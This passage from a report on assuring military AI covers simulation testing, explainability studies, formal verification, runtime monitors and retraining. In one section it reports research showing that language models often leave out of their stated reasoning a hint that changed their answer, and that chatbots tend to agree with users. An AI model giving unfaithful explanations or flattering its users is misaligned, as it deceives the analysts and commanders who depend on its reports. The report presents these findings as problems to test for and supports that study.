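Blanford and Williams examined this with sound in air, which is cheaper and easier to control than sonar under water. They moved a loudspeaker and four microphones along a rail in front of plastic spheres about 10 centimetres across. They used a layer of plastic pellets as the seabed and swept it with a broom between recordings. They also simulated the same scenes and tested whether 14 small networks could distinguish the real images from the simulated ones.

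They measured fidelity by putting each network's AUC at this task into the entropy formula *H*(*p*), which also measures a classifier's uncertainty, to get *α* = *H*(AUC).

If the network does no better than chance, AUC is 0.5 and *α* is 1, which means that network cannot distinguish the simulation from reality. If the network is always right, *α* is 0. The scale is strict, since an AUC of 0.9 already reduces *α* to 0.47.

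The networks distinguished simulated spheres on a flat board from real ones almost perfectly. When the researchers added the same kind of measured background to both, most networks did worse, although the sphere simulation had not improved. Simulated backgrounds without spheres mostly had an *α* below 0.1 (an AUC above about 0.987), and adding measured spheres made them harder to recognise too. Blanford and Williams conclude that a cruder simulation may be acceptable in a complicated scene.

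The experiment does not show whether this result would help mine hunting on rocky ground. The networks had to spot simulations, not mines, and a flaw that helps them spot a simulation may be irrelevant to mine detection or may ruin it. The images also lacked the acoustic shadows that sonar classifiers rely on.

The paper is also unclear about how finely engineers should simulate the background. It reports that *α* tended to fall as the researchers used more points per metre and describes this as rising fidelity, but it defines *α* so that a lower value means the simulation is easier to spot.

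Blanford and Williams suggest that simulated images indistinguishable from real ones may be sufficient for training but are perhaps not necessary. But the images must also cover the right range of situations, because a flawless picture of a fully exposed mine will not teach a network to find one that is half buried.

### Can a simulator test what it was not built to show?

The main objection to testing in simulation is that the test is circular. A simulator contains only effects that its developers thought of and managed to model. If nobody included snow, no number of simulated flights will reveal that snow makes a classifier miss aircraft, as it did in the German satellite study. The problem is worse if the classifier was trained in the same simulator, because it can then score well by relying on the simulator's inaccuracies.

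Simulation can still be useful despite these limits. A simulator may get the absolute error rate wrong but correctly predict that a classifier does worse from the rear than from the side. A force with money for 40 flights can then use most of them to test rear views. For this, the simulator only has to rank the risks it includes, which is much easier than certifying the classifier. The force should keep some flights for conditions chosen without the simulator's help, such as whatever weather turns up, because only those flights might reveal risks the simulator leaves out.

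Engineers can also measure the simulator's error and correct for it. Suppose a classifier succeeds in 86% of 10,000 simulated scenes. Engineers also run 100 live trials and simulate each one with the same vehicle, angle and weather. In eight cases the classifier succeeds in the simulation but fails live, and in two cases the reverse happens. The simulator therefore overstates the success rate by about 6 percentage points, and the corrected rate is 80%. The standard error of this estimate is about 3.1 percentage points, compared with 4 for the live trials alone. Achieving the same precision without simulation would take roughly 160 live trials.

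If the simulated and live results were unrelated, the standard error would rise to about 5.3 points, and the force would do better to ignore the simulator. The correction also holds only for the mix of conditions in the live trials. Still, the matched trials let a buyer check the simulator directly, and SAMPLE shows that researchers can build matched pairs of simulated and real radar data when they have good records of the original scene.

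NATO has published little research on whether simulators can predict when machine learning will fail. In the review by Granak and colleagues, the STO's research on AI in simulation up to 2021 mostly concerns military training and models of human behaviour. A training simulator can be useful to soldiers without predicting when a classifier will fail. Among NATO's work from 2025 and 2026, CMRE's demonstration simulator for the Italian Navy comes closest, because it is partly meant for testing underwater robots. But no public NATO study from those years appears to compare a learned component's failures in simulation with its failures at sea or in the air. Until someone publishes such a comparison, a navy has good reason to use a simulator to choose which sea trials to run, but not to replace them.

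## Do explanations help commanders and analysts use AI well?

Explanations can make soldiers more willing to act on AI advice, as a large Israeli study found in 2026. Showing that explanations improve decisions is much harder. None of NATO's public work on explainability appears to have measured whether they do, and in civilian experiments explanations have made people accept wrong advice as well as right.

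Many institutions have nonetheless treated explanation as a requirement. The 2022 review by NATO's Chief Scientist reports that STO research recommends explainable AI, and explainability is one of the alliance's principles of responsible use. Wood's *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024) notes that many bodies want to keep unexplainable AI out of weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Targeting in the Black Box* (2024) called on armed forces to make explainability a priority again.

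### Who needs to know what?

For the classifier that labels vehicles in radar images, a good explanation for one person may be useless to another.

| Person | Typical question | Useful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | What has the network learned to use? | Patterns across thousands of images, such as a reliance on gravel |
| Analyst | Should I believe this label? | The evidence in this image, within seconds |
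| Commander | What if I act on this and it is wrong? | Error rates in similar conditions, and what would change the recommendation |
| Investigator | Why did the unit act as it did? | The saved image, the software version and a copy of what the operator saw |

The investigator's needs are the easiest to overlook. De Marchi and colleagues wanted systems to make a record at the time of each decision, and this record would help to meet those needs.

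Lavigne, Kortemaa and colleagues give an example from cyber defence in *Visual Analytics for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*. A forensic analyst and a system administrator need different information about the same intrusion, but AI detection tools often send an alert with only the suspicious indicator and no context.

### Heat maps, counterfactuals and similar cases

A heat map colours the parts of an image that raised a network's score. It is quick to read and can look convincing even when it has little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) that some methods draw nearly the same map after researchers replace the network's weights with random numbers. Such a map mostly traces the edges in the picture.

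A counterfactual is a small change to the input that would have produced a different label. For example, the classifier might have labeled the image "truck" if one bright spot at the rear had been missing. Finding a counterfactual is mathematically the same problem as finding an adversarial example. Engineers have to restrict the search to physically plausible changes, or the result may be a faint pattern of pixels that means nothing to a commander.

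Software can also show the training images that the network treats as most similar. If the launchers in those images all stand on gravel, an analyst may notice at once, provided the country that recorded the images lets the analyst see them.

Interactive visual analysis lets users explore the data themselves by filtering it, tracing a result to its sources and watching how the output changes. This takes time, so it suits intelligence analysts better than air defence crews, who may have only seconds to act.

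### How LIME works

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) imitates a complicated classifier with a simple model that only has to be accurate near one image. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced it in 2016. The software divides the image into patches, hides various combinations of them and records the classifier's score each time. It then looks for the simple model *g* that minimises

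Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² + *Ω*(*g*),

where *f*(*z*) is the classifier's score for an altered image *z*. The weight *π*(*z*) is larger for images closer to the original, and *Ω*(*g*) is a penalty for complexity.

Suppose a radar image has just two patches, a vehicle and a treeline, and the classifier gives these scores for "launcher":

| Visible patches | Weight *π* | Classifier's score *f* | Simple model *g* |
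|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle and treeline | 1 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Treeline only | 0.5 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| Vehicle only | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

With no penalty for complexity, the best model that adds up the effects of the patches is

*g* = 0.16 + 0.18 × vehicle + 0.54 × treeline,

where each patch counts as 1 if it is visible and 0 if it is hidden. The treeline matters three times as much as the vehicle, so a developer has good reason to distrust this classifier despite its score of 0.90.

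The penalty can change the explanation. If it is 0.02 per patch, the total for the model above is 0.0036 for its errors plus 0.04 for its two patches, or 0.0436. A model with only the treeline, *g* = 0.28 + 0.54 × treeline, has a larger error of 0.0198 but a lower total of 0.0398, so LIME would choose it. A reader could then conclude that the vehicle made no difference, although hiding it lowers the classifier's score from 0.90 to 0.66.

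Hiding a patch also creates an image unlike any the sensor would record. A blacked-out patch is a particular problem in radar because it looks like a shadow, and real shadows are a clue to a vehicle's shape. The classifier may then be reacting to the false shadow rather than to the missing trees.

### NATO's studies have mostly left out the users

At a 2021 symposium, Felix Govaers presented a study that used chess as a stand-in for military operations and explained the moves. Chess is convenient because its rules are fixed and a strong program can check whether a move was good. But chess players see the whole board, while a commander has to act despite missing, late and false reports. The symposium's evaluator said the work needed more evidence, and no test of the explanations with officers appears to be public.

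The 2026 paper by Lavigne and colleagues is a position paper and reports no user test. The researchers, from six countries and a NATO agency, want analysts and AI to work through data together on interactive displays, with people making the decisions. They propose trying this on military data for cyber defence and intelligence.

Lavigne and colleagues write that explanations are often "only a necessary crutch" for users, who would ideally have a tool they can simply rely on. Where a decision could lead to deaths, they want developers to design explanations into the system from the start instead of adding them to an unreliable model. Developers alone can't guarantee that the system will behave correctly, though, because they often don't know how a force will use the software and may not be allowed to know.

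One proposal is to give some of the checking to a central team, like the security operations centres that watch computer networks for intruders. The team would monitor the AI for attacks and for changes in its input data, and could return to an earlier model if necessary. The analyst would then not have to judge both the enemy and the software within a few seconds. This arrangement might work badly for a submarine or a forward unit with poor communications, so it needs to be tested there as much as at headquarters.

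The STO has also taught the subject through SET-336, a lecture series on AI for military situational awareness that the Slovak Armed Forces Academy hosted on 12 and 13 June 2025. Wolfgang Koch of the German research institute Fraunhofer FKIE directed the series, and the lecturers included Paolo Braca from CMRE. The lectures did not test how people use explanations.

Swiss researchers won a best paper award at an STO symposium on modelling and simulation for work on explaining AI that manages a fleet of aircraft. According to SUPSI, the university where some of them work, having many aircraft makes the AI's behaviour harder to interpret. Explaining why one aircraft turned may require knowing what several others were about to do. The award shows that the STO values such work, but not whether the explanations would help a commander make better decisions.

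DARPA, by contrast, included experiments with users in its own explainability programme.

### Israeli soldiers and American cadets

The largest recent military study is *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. Its researchers built a replica of an AI system for choosing targets and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. Shereshevsky (2026), one of the researchers, reports in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* that participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from AI than when it came from human intelligence officers. The difference was greatest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

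According to the abstract reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), "explainable AI" features led to more thoughtful evaluations. A reader's comment on the post describes the added detail as three pieces of source data, which participants saw only in the second experiment. If so, the explanation was evidence about the target rather than an account of how the algorithm worked. Other differences between the two experiments may also have contributed to the result.

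The bigger limitation is that the main outcome was whether officers approved a strike. An explanation that persuades them to approve a justified strike counts the same as one that persuades them to hit the wrong building. The study is therefore good evidence that extra information changes soldiers' decisions, but only weak evidence that it improves them.

Shereshevsky also reports no sign of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. This seems to conflict with press reports, cited in the study, that Israeli operators approved suggestions from the Lavender targeting system in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, think those early reports were probably wrong. Soldiers may also take more care in an experiment than on duty with a queue of targets waiting.

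Kahn and colleagues measured accuracy but did not test explanations. In May 2025, 236 US Army cadets at West Point had up to ten seconds to judge from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it was friendly or hostile. They then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers chose at random whether the advice was right. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public, aged 25 or under and with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

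| Easier trials with AI advice | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Number of trials | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not switch when the AI was right | 44.4% | 45.1% |

Only about half of these trials included wrong advice, so when the AI was wrong, cadets followed it about 8% of the time and the public about 18%.

The last row is harder to interpret because it seems to include everyone who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Its trial numbers match the total number of easier trials with AI advice. Kahn and colleagues call the result algorithm aversion, meaning undue distrust of a machine, but it doesn't show that cadets rejected nearly half of the good advice they needed.

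The two groups also differed in skill. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified only 52%, barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. Even after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, the cadets followed wrong advice less often, but the comparison can't show whether military training was the cause.

A single sentence about testing clearly affected the cadets, who changed their answer in 8.5% of trials when they were told the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6% when they were told testing was still under way. The public responded almost the same way to both descriptions. Kahn and colleagues see this as a sign that the cadets' trust was better calibrated. In the experiment, however, the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right, so paying attention to it couldn't improve accuracy.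 In a real unit, it could help a great deal if the testing was sound, but could mislead users otherwise.

### When more trust makes decisions worse

Suppose an analyst and an AI disagree about whether a vehicle is a launcher, so that exactly one of them is right. Let *q* be the share of such disagreements in which the AI is right. The analyst then accepts a share *a* of the AI's right advice and a share *b* of its wrong advice. The analyst's final accuracy in these cases is

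*qa* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *b*).

If an explanation only makes the analyst trust the AI more, it raises *a* and *b* by the same amount *t*, and accuracy changes by *t*(2*q* − 1). With *t* = 0.2, accuracy rises by 4 percentage points if the AI is right in 60% of disagreements, and falls by 4 points if it is right in 40%. A persuasive explanation therefore does the most damage where the classifier is least reliable, for example at a snow-covered airfield. To be safe there, an explanation must be less convincing when the AI is wrong than when it is right.

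Civilian experiments give little reason to expect explanations to help commanders and analysts use AI well. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues, including LIME co-inventor Ribeiro, had people judge the tone of reviews and answer questions from a law school admission test with help from an AI. The people and the AI did better together than either did alone, but explanations didn't add to the improvement. They made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

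Kahn and colleagues similarly warn, citing a 2025 review by Romeo and Conti, that explanations that are too simple or too demanding can increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. Designs that make users check the answer for themselves work better. Another review they cite, by Lyell and Coiera, found that people miss more errors when a system is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies, so better classifiers may make human checking worse.

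Distrust can also do harm. Kahn and colleagues mention the USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under great stress, overrode it. An explanation might have helped, but only if the crew had had time to read it and been willing to believe it.

### Can a language model explain itself?

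Heat maps and LIME explain a classifier's output through separate calculations, whereas a language model generates its explanation the same way it generated its answer. If an officer asks why the model rated a convoy as hostile, the reply may be sensible, well written and supported by real reports, but still leave out what determined the rating.

Researchers can test whether a model's explanation is faithful by adding a hint to a question. If the model changes its answer to the one in the hint, the hint caused the change, and a faithful explanation should mention it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). When the models used a hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39%. Much newer models have replaced both, so the percentages are out of date, but the test is still useful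 for any model that a force plans to buy.

In intelligence work, the hint that sways a chatbot's answer is often the officer's own opinion. Lavigne and colleagues warn that chatbots tend to agree with their users, which is dangerous when analysts are supposed to weigh competing hypotheses. An officer who asks for evidence that a convoy is preparing an attack may get a confident case for an attack. The officer can check for this in under a minute by asking again with the opposite assumption. If the assessment reverses, the stated reasons probably didn't determine it.

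Lavigne and colleagues want the software to show which sources it relied on and how it reached its conclusion. This is most useful when the software itself logs the documents the model received. If the model writes the list of sources, the list can be as unfaithful as any other explanation. Even an accurate log doesn't show which of the documents the model used. But an analyst can open a cited report and check whether it supports the claim, which matters more in practice than knowing how the model produced it.

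NATO has begun work on these systems. The Belgian Royal Military Academy's *IST-HFM-225* records a specialists' meeting on military uses of generative AI in Wachtberg, Germany, from 18 to 20 March 2025. No user tests from the meeting appear to be public. The task group SAS-SCI-207 is meant to produce a standard framework for assessing language models, according to the academy's *NATO STO RTG SAS-SCI-207*.

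*Trust But Verify*, from the US Air Force's Air University, takes a similar approach. It compares language models on tests of qualities such as truthfulness and robustness, and concludes that none is perfect but some suit a given mission better than others. Such scores can help a force choose a model, but an officer can't use them to determine whether a particular answer is wrong.

### Showing uncertainty instead

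An alternative is to show the analyst how likely the AI is to be wrong. The AI's stated probabilities are calibrated if, for example, 80% of the labels it gives with 80% confidence are correct.

Suppose an AI labels 100 images. It is 96% confident on 75 of them and 52% confident on the other 25, and it is well calibrated, so it gets 72 + 13 = 85 right. An analyst working alone gets 80% right in both groups. If the analyst accepts the AI's 75 confident labels and labels the other 25 alone, together they get 72 + 20 = 92 right, more than either would alone. The analyst doesn't need to know how the AI reached its labels.

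The benefit depends on the analyst being good at the images that the AI often gets wrong. Suppose the analyst instead gets 90% of the easy images and 50% of the hard ones right, which is still 80% overall. The same rule then gives only 84.5 correct labels on average, slightly fewer than always accepting the AI's answer. Blurred images will often lead to this result because they are hard for both the analyst and the AI. In a 2020 civilian experiment, Zhang, Liao and Bellamy similarly found that showing the AI's confidence helped people judge when to trust it, but didn't by itself make their decisions more accurate.

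Distribution shift also makes calibration worse, so a network that has never encountered snow may give a wrong answer with 96% confidence. An explanation could help, because users who see a map highlighting a parking position instead of the aircraft have a warning that the confidence score doesn't give them. Lavigne and colleagues also want displays to show uncertainty, but they expect this to increase users' confidence, although a good display should reduce it in conditions the network has not seen, such as snow.

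On present evidence, explanations are more useful to developers than to analysts working under time pressure. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on the treeline can test the idea on a thousand images, whereas an analyst must make a decision about a single image. Analysts should first get a realistic estimate of how often the system is wrong in current conditions, along with the source data they need to check its answer.

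An STO task group could test this at modest cost. It would show officers images with known labels, give them a mix of right and wrong advice, and randomly assign some officers to see explanations and others only confidence scores. The group would need about 275 independent decisions with wrong advice under each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in accepted wrong advice from 18% to 28%. Decisions by the same officer are not fully independent, so a few dozen officers per condition might not be quite enough, but a hundred probably would be.

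## Can a learned component be verified before it is used?

Engineers can verify a learned component before use, but only against requirements narrow enough to write down. For example, they can show that a classifier rarely fails on a certain mix of images, or that no tiny change to a particular image will alter its label, but not that it will recognise every tank an army meets.

The STO's own assessments were more pessimistic. Specialists at IST-160 thought the code had outgrown formal analysis. Granak and colleagues saw no way to verify AI output, but hoped to ease the problem with better interfaces and a better understanding of how people and machines interact.

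The program that runs a neural network is fairly short, so its size was probably not the main obstacle to verification, at least for a classifier. Engineers can check that the program multiplies, adds and compares numbers correctly. But even when the arithmetic is correct, bad weights can make the network label a truck as a tank.

### Nobody can write down what a tank looks like

Ordinary verification compares a program with a specification. *Understanding, Assessing, and Mitigating Safety Risks in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Kroll and Berzins, 2022), a study for US naval aviation, describes two ways to write a specification. Engineers can state the correct output for each input, or they can prescribe the rules for computing it. Either works for software that calculates how far an aircraft can fly on its remaining fuel.

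A specification for recognising tanks can't list the correct answer for every possible image, because there are far too many. It can't state a rule either, because nobody knows one, which is largely why a network is trained for the task. The training images and the loss function serve as the specification instead. If all the tanks in those images stood on gravel, then gravel is part of the specification, and a network that relies on it fully meets the specification.

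People can write down requirements for some learned components. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) studied 45 small networks for an experimental system that keeps unmanned aircraft from colliding. The inputs were five numbers, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so engineers could state what the network should advise when that aircraft was far away and much slower. The researchers proved that networks met several such requirements and found inputs on which networks violated others. The same approach does not carry over to target recognition because a radar image has no input that gives the distance to a tank.

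### How many tests without a failure?

Without a specification, engineers can still count mistakes. If a classifier fails on a share *p* of images, the probability that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of *p* or higher with 95% confidence, engineers need enough tests to make this probability at most 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so *n* ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

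The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, so *n* is about 3/*p*.

| Failure rate to rule out | Tests needed, all without a failure |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million |

If the engineers decide beforehand to allow one failure, they need more tests, about 4,740, to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000. Passing does not make a system safe for every purpose, because a classifier with a failure rate just under 1 in 1,000 can still mislabel almost 100 objects a day if it sorts 100,000 a day.

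The formula also assumes that the tests are independent and come from the conditions of use, which is hard to arrange. An air force might collect 2,995 images on 30 flights. If images from the same flight tend to succeed or fail together because they share the weather and viewing angle, the evidence is closer to 30 tests than to 2,995, and it rules out only failure rates above about one flight in ten. If all 30 flights took place in summer, the result gives no assurance about winter. Simulated tests can add to the count, but only to the extent that the simulator predicts real failures.

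### Proving that a label cannot change

A proof can cover every change to an input within a set limit, including changes that no tester would think of. The simplest method, interval arithmetic, carries the lowest and highest possible value of each number through the network.

Take a toy classifier that uses only the brightness of two patches, *x*₁ = 0.6 and *x*₂ = 0.4. It has two hidden units, which keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero:

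*h*₁ = max(0, *x*₁ − *x*₂) and *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂).

The score is *s* = *h*₁ + *h*₂ − 0.7, and a positive score means "launcher". For this image *s* = 0.2 + 1.0 − 0.7 = 0.5.

If an attacker can change each brightness by up to 0.1, *x*₁ lies between 0.5 and 0.7, and *x*₂ between 0.3 and 0.5. The difference *x*₁ − *x*₂ is at least 0 and the sum is at least 0.8, so the score is at least 0 + 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1. The score stays positive, which proves that no permitted change can alter the label. Researchers call this a certified bound.

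With a limit of 0.2, the same calculation gives a lowest score of 0 + 0.6 − 0.7 = −0.1, so it proves nothing. Yet the label is still safe. The calculation combined the worst case for *h*₁ with the worst case for *h*₂, and the two cannot occur together. Splitting the problem solves this:

- If *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂, the score equals 2*x*₁ − 0.7, which is at least 0.1 because *x*₁ is at least 0.4.
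- If *x*₂ is larger, *h*₁ is zero and the score is *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 0.7. Both values are then at least 0.4, so the score is again at least 0.1.

Splitting a proof into cases can also require a great deal of computation. Every hidden unit that may be either zero or positive can double the number of cases, so 30 such units can produce more than a billion. Good tools avoid most of the splitting by calculating tighter bounds first. By 2025 the best tools could verify some networks with millions of weights when the permitted changes were small. No comparable public result seems to exist for the language models of 2026, which can have thousands of times as many weights. It is also unclear what anyone would prove about them, since a requirement such as "gives an accurate summary of the intelligence" has no mathematical definition.

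Even for images, proven robustness is much lower than robustness measured under attack. On the common colour-photograph benchmark, with changes limited to 8 grey levels, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, proved for a little over 40% of the test images that the network's label was correct and that no change within the limit could alter it. The best accuracy measured under attack on that benchmark is about 74%. These figures come from different networks, because a network that is easy to verify is usually less accurate to begin with.

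Randomised smoothing scales to much larger networks, because engineers only have to run the network many times on noisy copies of an image. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, showed that the winning label cannot change within a distance of

*R* = *σ*Φ⁻¹(*q*),

where *σ* is the strength of the noise, *q* is the share of noisy copies that get the winning label, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative probability. The distance is the square root of the summed squares of all pixel changes. With *σ* = 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 and *q* = 0.99, *R* is about 0.58. Spread evenly over an image of 100 by 100 pixels, that allows about 1.5 grey levels per pixel. Three new points at full brightness on dark ground would exceed it, and a crew could conceivably make those with metal reflectors. Engineers also have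 to estimate *q* from a sample, so this guarantee comes with a confidence level, just as a test result does.

Certified bounds, like adversarial frequency, show whether a model's label for an image can change, but not whether the label is correct. Each bound also applies to a single image, and only to changes far smaller than those caused by snow or camouflage nets.

### Watching the component in use

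Engineers can also leave the learned component unverified and verify something simpler that keeps it within limits. An underwater robot with a learned route planner might have to stay at least 5 metres above a flat seabed. The robot sinks at no more than half a metre per second, a monitor checks its height every second, and a backup controller needs four seconds to stop the descent. In the worst case the robot sinks 2.5 metres before it stops, so the backup must take over at 7.5 metres. Engineers then have to verify the height sensor, the monitor and the backup, which all have ordinary specifications, but they don't need to understand how the planner chooses routes.

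The US Department of Defense (2025) recommends this approach, called runtime assurance, in its guidebook on developmental testing of autonomous systems, and DARPA's Assured Autonomy programme funded research on it. Runtime assurance suits vehicles better than classifiers, because no simple backup can supply the right label, so a classifier's monitor can only withhold doubtful answers.

How much a monitor helps depends on how often the classifier is wrong. A hypothetical monitor catches 80% of wrong labels and needlessly withholds 5% of right ones. If the classifier mislabels 20 of 1,000 images, the monitor lets through 935 labels, of which 4 (about 0.4%) are wrong. In snow, the classifier might mislabel half of the images. Even if the monitor still worked just as well, it would then let through 575 labels, of which 100 (about one in six) would be wrong. A monitor for unusual inputs therefore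 also needs an alarm that sounds when the share of images it withholds rises sharply, as it does in this example, from about 7% to 43%.

A person can serve as the monitor, as the specialists at IST-160 wanted. Kroll and Berzins are sceptical, citing research that people who supervise automated systems often do it badly because they misread what mode the machine is in, tire of alarms, or lose skills they no longer practise. Human supervision therefore needs testing as much as the software does.

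### Putting the evidence into an argument

Tests, proofs and monitors each leave gaps that another method may fill. A safety argument, or assurance case, sets out a claim, the evidence for it and the reasoning that connects the two. For the claim that analysts can safely use a classifier to count aircraft at five known airfields from April to October, it might contain these parts:

| Part of the claim | Evidence | Where it could be wrong |
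|---|---|---|
| It misses fewer than 1 aircraft in 100 | 299 independent aircraft, all found | The aircraft came from other airfields |
| Slight noise does not change its labels | Certified bounds for a sample of images | Real noise exceeds the limit |
| Unusual images go to an analyst | Trials of the monitor with odd images | Something odd in a new way turns up |
| Analysts catch the remaining errors in time | A trial with real analysts and a realistic workload | The workload is heavier in a crisis |

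If the four parts are independent and each has a 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four are true is about 81%. Writing the argument down lets a reviewer challenge the weakest row instead of debating whether the system is "trustworthy".

The Department of Defense also includes assurance cases in its guidebook, along with certification for particular tasks. But a safety argument can be worse than useless if its writers already believe the conclusion. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although contractors had completed a safety case for the type. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 official review found the document full of errors and blamed, among other things, a general assumption that the Nimrod was safe anyway after 30 years of flying. Engineers could inspect the Nimrod's ordinary fuel pipes and ducts, whereas AI did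 not even have an established method for assurance cases, which Kroll and Berzins described in 2022 as ad hoc.

### What the STO's groups have recommended

The STO was studying how to certify military software long before deep learning. *Validation, Verification and Certification of Embedded Systems* (Craigen, Juristo and colleagues, 2005), the final report of task group IST-027, surveyed the methods and standards then used for software built into equipment. These depended on someone being able to write a specification.

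The most relevant recent recommendation comes from IST-164, a group on the security of unmanned vehicles, which asked future researchers for a more comprehensive approach to verifying and validating autonomous vehicles (NATO STO, 2024). According to its abstract, the group produced a framework that links risks to the mission, the vehicle and its components, with ready-made catalogues of threats and protective measures. It mainly considered cyber attacks on medium-sized vehicles with basic automated navigation.

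Other panels have done related work. The systems panel ran SCI-335, a study of autonomy "from a system perspective", and an exploratory team, SCI-ET-065, on how to quantify trust in complex autonomous systems. The vehicle panel's AVT-341 worked on methods for assessing how well autonomous ground vehicles handle terrain, and NATO STO's 2024 programme includes a follow-on demonstration, AVT-408. The panel also planned a workshop in Riga for October 2025, announced in NATO STO's *AVT 407 Research Workshop on System Qualification and Certification by Analysis*. Certification by analysis replaces some physical tests with calculations, which would save money but requires trustworthy models. None of these activities appears to have published recommendations on learned components.

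The information systems panel has come closest to treating assurance as a separate subject. Trifiletti's *NATO Leverages MITRE's AI Expertise* describes an exploratory team, led by staff of the non-profit US research organisation MITRE, that wanted allies to share data on weaknesses in AI systems and to practise attacking those systems. One of the team's leaders worried that an officer who does not understand an AI tool will go back to older methods. Two related task groups were due to start in 2024, IST-215 on AI assurance and security and IST-221 on defence against adversarial attacks.

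The panel then held a symposium on AI security and assurance, IST-210, in Virginia in October 2025. The NATO S&T Journal invited longer versions of selected papers by February 2026. If IST-215 runs for the usual three years, it will end in about 2027. So far, the STO has said publicly that better verification is necessary, but not how engineers should do it.

### What the ETSI report adds

Civilian guidance is more concrete. ETSI's *Test Methodology and Test Specification for ML-based Systems* (2025), a technical report from a European standards body, covers eight quality criteria, including correctness, robustness and explainability, and describes eleven test methods. It also identifies what to test in each phase, from the first idea through training and integration to operation. A buyer who tests only the finished network would miss, for example, a fault in the software that prepares its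 training data. The eleven methods do not include mathematical proof, though it overlaps with static analysis, in which engineers examine software without running it.

Metamorphic testing is the most interesting method for a component without a specification. Engineers change the input in a way that should have a known effect on the output, then check for that effect, so they do not need to know the right label. For example, a classifier that identifies a truck in an overhead photograph should still do so when the photograph is turned by 90 degrees. But the change has to suit the sensor. In a radar image, the shadow always points away from the radar, so turning the image produces one the radar could never have recorded. A better test is to paste the vehicle and its shadow onto another patch of similar ground, which might expose a classifier that relies on the surrounding gravel to identify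 the vehicle.

The method can find failures in thousands of unlabelled images, and armed forces have many such images. Like a certified bound, it cannot show that the labels are right.

### What happens to the evidence after retraining

The European Defence Agency's *Test, Validation, and Verification* warns that testing all possible scenarios becomes unfeasible as autonomous systems learn from each interaction. Such exhaustive testing was never feasible for an image classifier, and a system need not keep learning in service. Flaherty, in *AI certification*, cites the US aviation regulator's distinction between software that is "machine-learned" and software that is still learning. A trained network with fixed weights is deterministic, so engineers can test the same network that the force will use, but verification becomes difficult when a new version replaces it.

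| Evidence for the old version | What remains after retraining |
|---|---|
| Tests without a failure | Nothing directly, but engineers can rerun them on images they kept out of training |
| Certified bounds | Nothing directly, but software can recalculate them |
| A monitor with a fixed physical limit | All of it, if the vehicle moves and responds as before |
| A monitor that uses the network's internal features | Little, because those features have changed |
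| A safety argument | Its structure, with new evidence in most rows |

Rerunning old tests takes little effort, but a pass becomes less convincing each time. If engineers train ten versions that each fail on exactly 1 image in 1,000, and their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one version passes all 2,995 tests is about 40%. That version would have passed mostly by luck. An independent laboratory could hold the test images and limit the number of attempts, perhaps within the network of test centres that NATO plans.

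Part of the old evidence can carry over if the new version behaves much like the old one. Whenever the new version is wrong, either the old one was wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

error rate of the new version ≤ error rate of the old version + rate of disagreement.

Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so engineers can use images from ordinary operations. If tests have shown with 95% confidence that the old version fails on fewer than 1 image in 1,000, and the two versions agree on all of 2,995 new images, engineers can be at least 90% confident that the new version fails on fewer than 2 in 1,000. The confidence is lower because either result could be wrong.

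The bound is most useful for small updates. If an air force retrains a classifier to cope with snow, the new version should disagree with the old one on snowy images, so the force needs new labelled images from winter flights. On summer images, where the two versions should hardly differ, comparing them without labels may be enough, which would let the force reserve its test flights for snowy conditions.

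## What changes when allies share data and models?

Sharing gives allies more varied training data, and a lack of variety caused many of the failures described so far. A classifier trained on images from Norwegian winters would probably miss fewer aircraft in the snow. But shared data and models can reveal secrets, and one compromised partner can corrupt a jointly trained model. A system built from several nations' models also has error rates that none of them measured. NATO's research groups have said more in public about wanting to share than about solving these problems, so most of the measurements come from outside those groups.

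### A trained network can give away secrets too

A radar image of a vehicle reveals how good the radar is and that the country managed to record the vehicle. Countries may therefore withhold their best images even from close allies, who need those images most.

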